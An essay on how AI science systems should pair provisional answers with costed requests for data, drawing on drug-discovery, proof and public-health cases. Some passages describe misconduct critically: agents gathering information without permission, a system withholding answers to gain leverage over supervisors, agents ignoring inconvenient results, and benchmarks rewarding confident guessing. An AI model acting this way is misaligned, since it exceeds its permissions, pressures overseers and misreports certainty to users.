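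Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *That Alien Message* that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A computational physicist writing as titotal replies in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the frames don't contain the necessary evidence. The gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each by only about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. A camera in an accelerating spaceship would also record the same fall as a camera on Earth.

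Both could be right, because Yudkowsky claims only that relativity would be on the list, while titotal asks whether the frames could favour it over its rivals. Better reasoning can fix a search failure and can sometimes supply a missing hypothesis, but with a data failure it can only help choose the experiment that will fix it. A system should therefore first check whether its own data, or any published data, would distinguish between its candidate hypotheses.

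### Laboratories already have a queue

In a 2024 passage quoted by the economist Jones, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested asking which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high. Laboratory time is already one of them in much of experimental science. Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 American and British scientists for a report published in September 2026. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, cautions that participants came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

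The laboratories' backlog isn't a sufficient reason for systems to stop asking for experiments, because an answer drawn from existing data also joins the queue if it still needs a test. A system that gives such an answer without asking for an experiment also leaves somebody else to work out how to test it.

A well-chosen request for data can reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs to run. Suppose a laboratory has eight equally probable explanations for one result, and exactly one is true. Testing them one at a time takes 4.4 experiments on average. If each experiment can instead rule out half of the remaining explanations, three are enough. This works only if the explanations address the same question and such experiments exist, but an agent that has generated all eight explanations is well placed to look for those experiments.

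Laboratories will still have to turn some requests down. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says his team had not measured the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though he suspects that many are worth considering. He expects AI to help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value. A ranking that favours feasibility will keep selecting easy experiments with modest results. About half of the scientists surveyed said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

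### A provisional answer with a request attached

A system can avoid both silence and false certainty by reporting four things:

- its best answer, and how confident it is in it
- the rival answers that the data have not ruled out
- the observation that would best separate them, and what each possible result would mean
- the cost, duration and risks of making that observation

In the toy case with measurements at x = 0 and x = 1, the system would report y = x, list y = x² as an alternative that fits equally well, and ask for a reading at x = 2. The user could then act on y = x immediately or take the reading first, a choice they would not see if the system reported only y = x.

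Software can already supply some of the costs. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that Ginkgo Bioworks has an agent that reads a plain-language protocol and immediately prices the experiment for the company's automated laboratory. The confidence figure is harder to get right. Google DeepMind points to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, but says that doing the same for open-ended scientific reasoning is an unsolved problem.

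A system could keep asking for data forever, because another rival explanation is always conceivable. The value of perfect information limits how much the system can justify spending on new data. In the earlier example, this limit was 20 for a system that was 80% sure, and it would be 1 for a system that was 99% sure. But the limit stays high if the results remain inconclusive or the system is chronically underconfident, so people also need to set a total budget and a deadline.

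The people supervising a system also need to be able to refuse its requests. An instrument requires money, equipment and access, and the system requesting it has usually been built to prioritize the answer over other uses of those resources. Agents have already gathered information without permission. Refusal is easier if the system gives its provisional answer first. If it withheld the answer until it got the instrument, every refusal would leave the user without an answer, and the system would have leverage over its supervisors.

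Some experiments are too dangerous to run, even if they would be very informative. Making a virus more contagious might show which mutations help it spread, but an accident could do far more harm than the answer would do good. A system that considers only the price of materials would rank such an experiment too highly, so a reviewer without a stake in the result should assess the risk. The system can then look for a safer observation, such as comparing samples that hospitals have already collected, even if it is less decisive.

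Reviewing every request could become a bottleneck. Hall reports that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. A laboratory could approve a class of cheap, safe measurements in advance, up to a fixed budget, and keep individual review for new instruments, hazardous materials and anything involving patients or animals.

This format doesn't solve the problem of the missing hypothesis, and a list of rivals may look complete when it isn't. The system can at least report results that none of its candidates explains, provided it doesn't disregard those results, as research agents often do.

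### A mathematical proof

A computer-checked proof needs no further data, so the system should ask the user to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, and then answer.

Many proofs are still written in ordinary mathematical prose. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a program that writes such proofs with another that looks for flaws, and in February 2026 it solved six of ten unpublished research problems within a week. Because this kind of checker can miss errors, a system should ask for a formal version of the proof or, if that is impractical, for an expert to review it. Thang Luong, who led the work, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them, so a system should identify the steps that most need a human reader.

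Without a proof, the provisional answer is a conjecture. Checking more cases changes it only if one of them is a counterexample, and as with the estimate for the number of primes, the first counterexample may be far beyond what any computer can check. Asking for more computing time to search for a proof is often better than asking for more cases.

### A proposed drug target

Drug research suits the provisional approach much better. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a report in *Nature*, describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute, used Co-Scientist to look for ways to attack MYC, a protein that is out of control in most cancers. Overnight the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected 107. The remaining strategy was to stick together the clusters of proteins that switch on the MYC gene, so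 that the cell could no longer read the DNA. A company co-founded by the head of Pertl's laboratory was trying the opposite, dissolving the clusters.

This already has most of the parts of a good provisional answer, including a leading proposal and an obvious rival. A first test could treat cancer cells with each and measure how active the gene remains. If neither treatment reduces its activity, the laboratory can drop both before paying for animal studies. If one does, the result justifies only the next test, because many treatments that work on cells fail in patients.

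The system could first have asked the user a much quicker question, about whether it had understood the problem. That would have taken a minute. Instead, Pertl and a colleague spent almost an hour before the overnight run correcting its reading of the problem. It had taken the protein clusters for the drug instead of the target, and had assumed that they always switch genes on, when some switch them off. Without these corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem. Someone with expertise in cancer biology had to notice that the system needed to ask.

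Weeks later, Pertl reran the request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. That answer may have been accurate, but it gave her little to act on. A more useful reply would have included the cheapest informative test and the amount by which it exceeded her budget, so that she could look for a partner or more money.

A second case shows why testing a candidate matters more than the argument for it. Gary Peltz of Stanford University drew on decades of expertise to choose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, two of the system's drugs blocked the scarring and neither of his helped. Comparing the reasons for each choice could not have revealed this, and the cell tests give only a provisional answer about patients.

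### An urgent public-health decision

When a decision can't wait for the best available evidence, officials can often act and collect data at the same time. Suppose a town has 100 new infections a day, and investigators think there is a 70% chance that the source is the water supply and a 30% chance that it is food. A laboratory can find out in three days. If boiling water stops infections from that source, issuing a boil-water notice now prevents 210 infections on average, compared with waiting for the result. There is also a 30% chance that people boil water for three days unnecessarily. The town should issue the notice immediately and still pay for the test, because if the source is food, the notice won't help, and without a test people may keep eating it.

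The case for acting first is weaker when the action is hard to reverse. In 1976, the US government planned to vaccinate the whole country after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base. At an early meeting of the government's advisers, the public-health professor Russell Alexander asked what new evidence would change their minds, but got no clear answer. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the programme ended after some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder. A request in the form described above would have had to include an answer to Alexander's question, such as a plan to store the vaccine unless the virus appeared outside the base.

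Emergencies also create pressure to answer from whatever data exist. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19. The review found that none had produced a clinically useful tool, because their methods were flawed. New experiments can be surprisingly fast. A British trial that began randomly assigning hospital patients to treatments in March 2020 had shown by June that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not reduce deaths. It also found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors treated everyone in the meantime, so the trial didn't delay care.

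A discovery system advising officials should therefore answer immediately, identify which measures would be easy to reverse, and propose data collection that can start alongside them. Officials must decide how to weigh infections against disruption, because no measurement will settle that.

### Benchmarks that want one answer

Most benchmarks give a system no reason to ask for new data before answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher.

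In a talk on the same work, Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, proposes training models to answer only when they are confident enough. A scoring rule can encourage this by penalizing errors heavily. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, a model that is right with probability p averages 4p − 3 points when it answers. Answering therefore scores better than "I don't know" only when p is above 75%.

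That rule rewards a system for admitting ignorance, but not for identifying the data that would resolve it. A system that writes "I don't know" gets zero, and so does one that writes "y = x or y = x², and a reading at x = 2 would settle it", although the second reply is far more useful to a scientist. Adding an option for insufficient data, as Zhang and Li did with their biology questions, has the same limitation.

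To reward good requests for data, a benchmark has to grant them. It could supply the requested observation, deduct a stated number of points, and let the system answer again. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a system that is 60% sure could become 90% sure through a request that deducts 0.1 points. Its expected score would be 0.8 if it asks and 0.6 if it guesses. Microsoft's diagnostic benchmark, which puts prices on medical tests, comes close to this design, although its systems can order only tests that already exist. A benchmark of this kind should also include problems that the original data can settle, so that unnecessary requests lower the score. If a benchmark accepts only one reply, the system in the example scores zero by asking and an average of 0.6 by guessing, so developers who select systems by score will keep those that guess.
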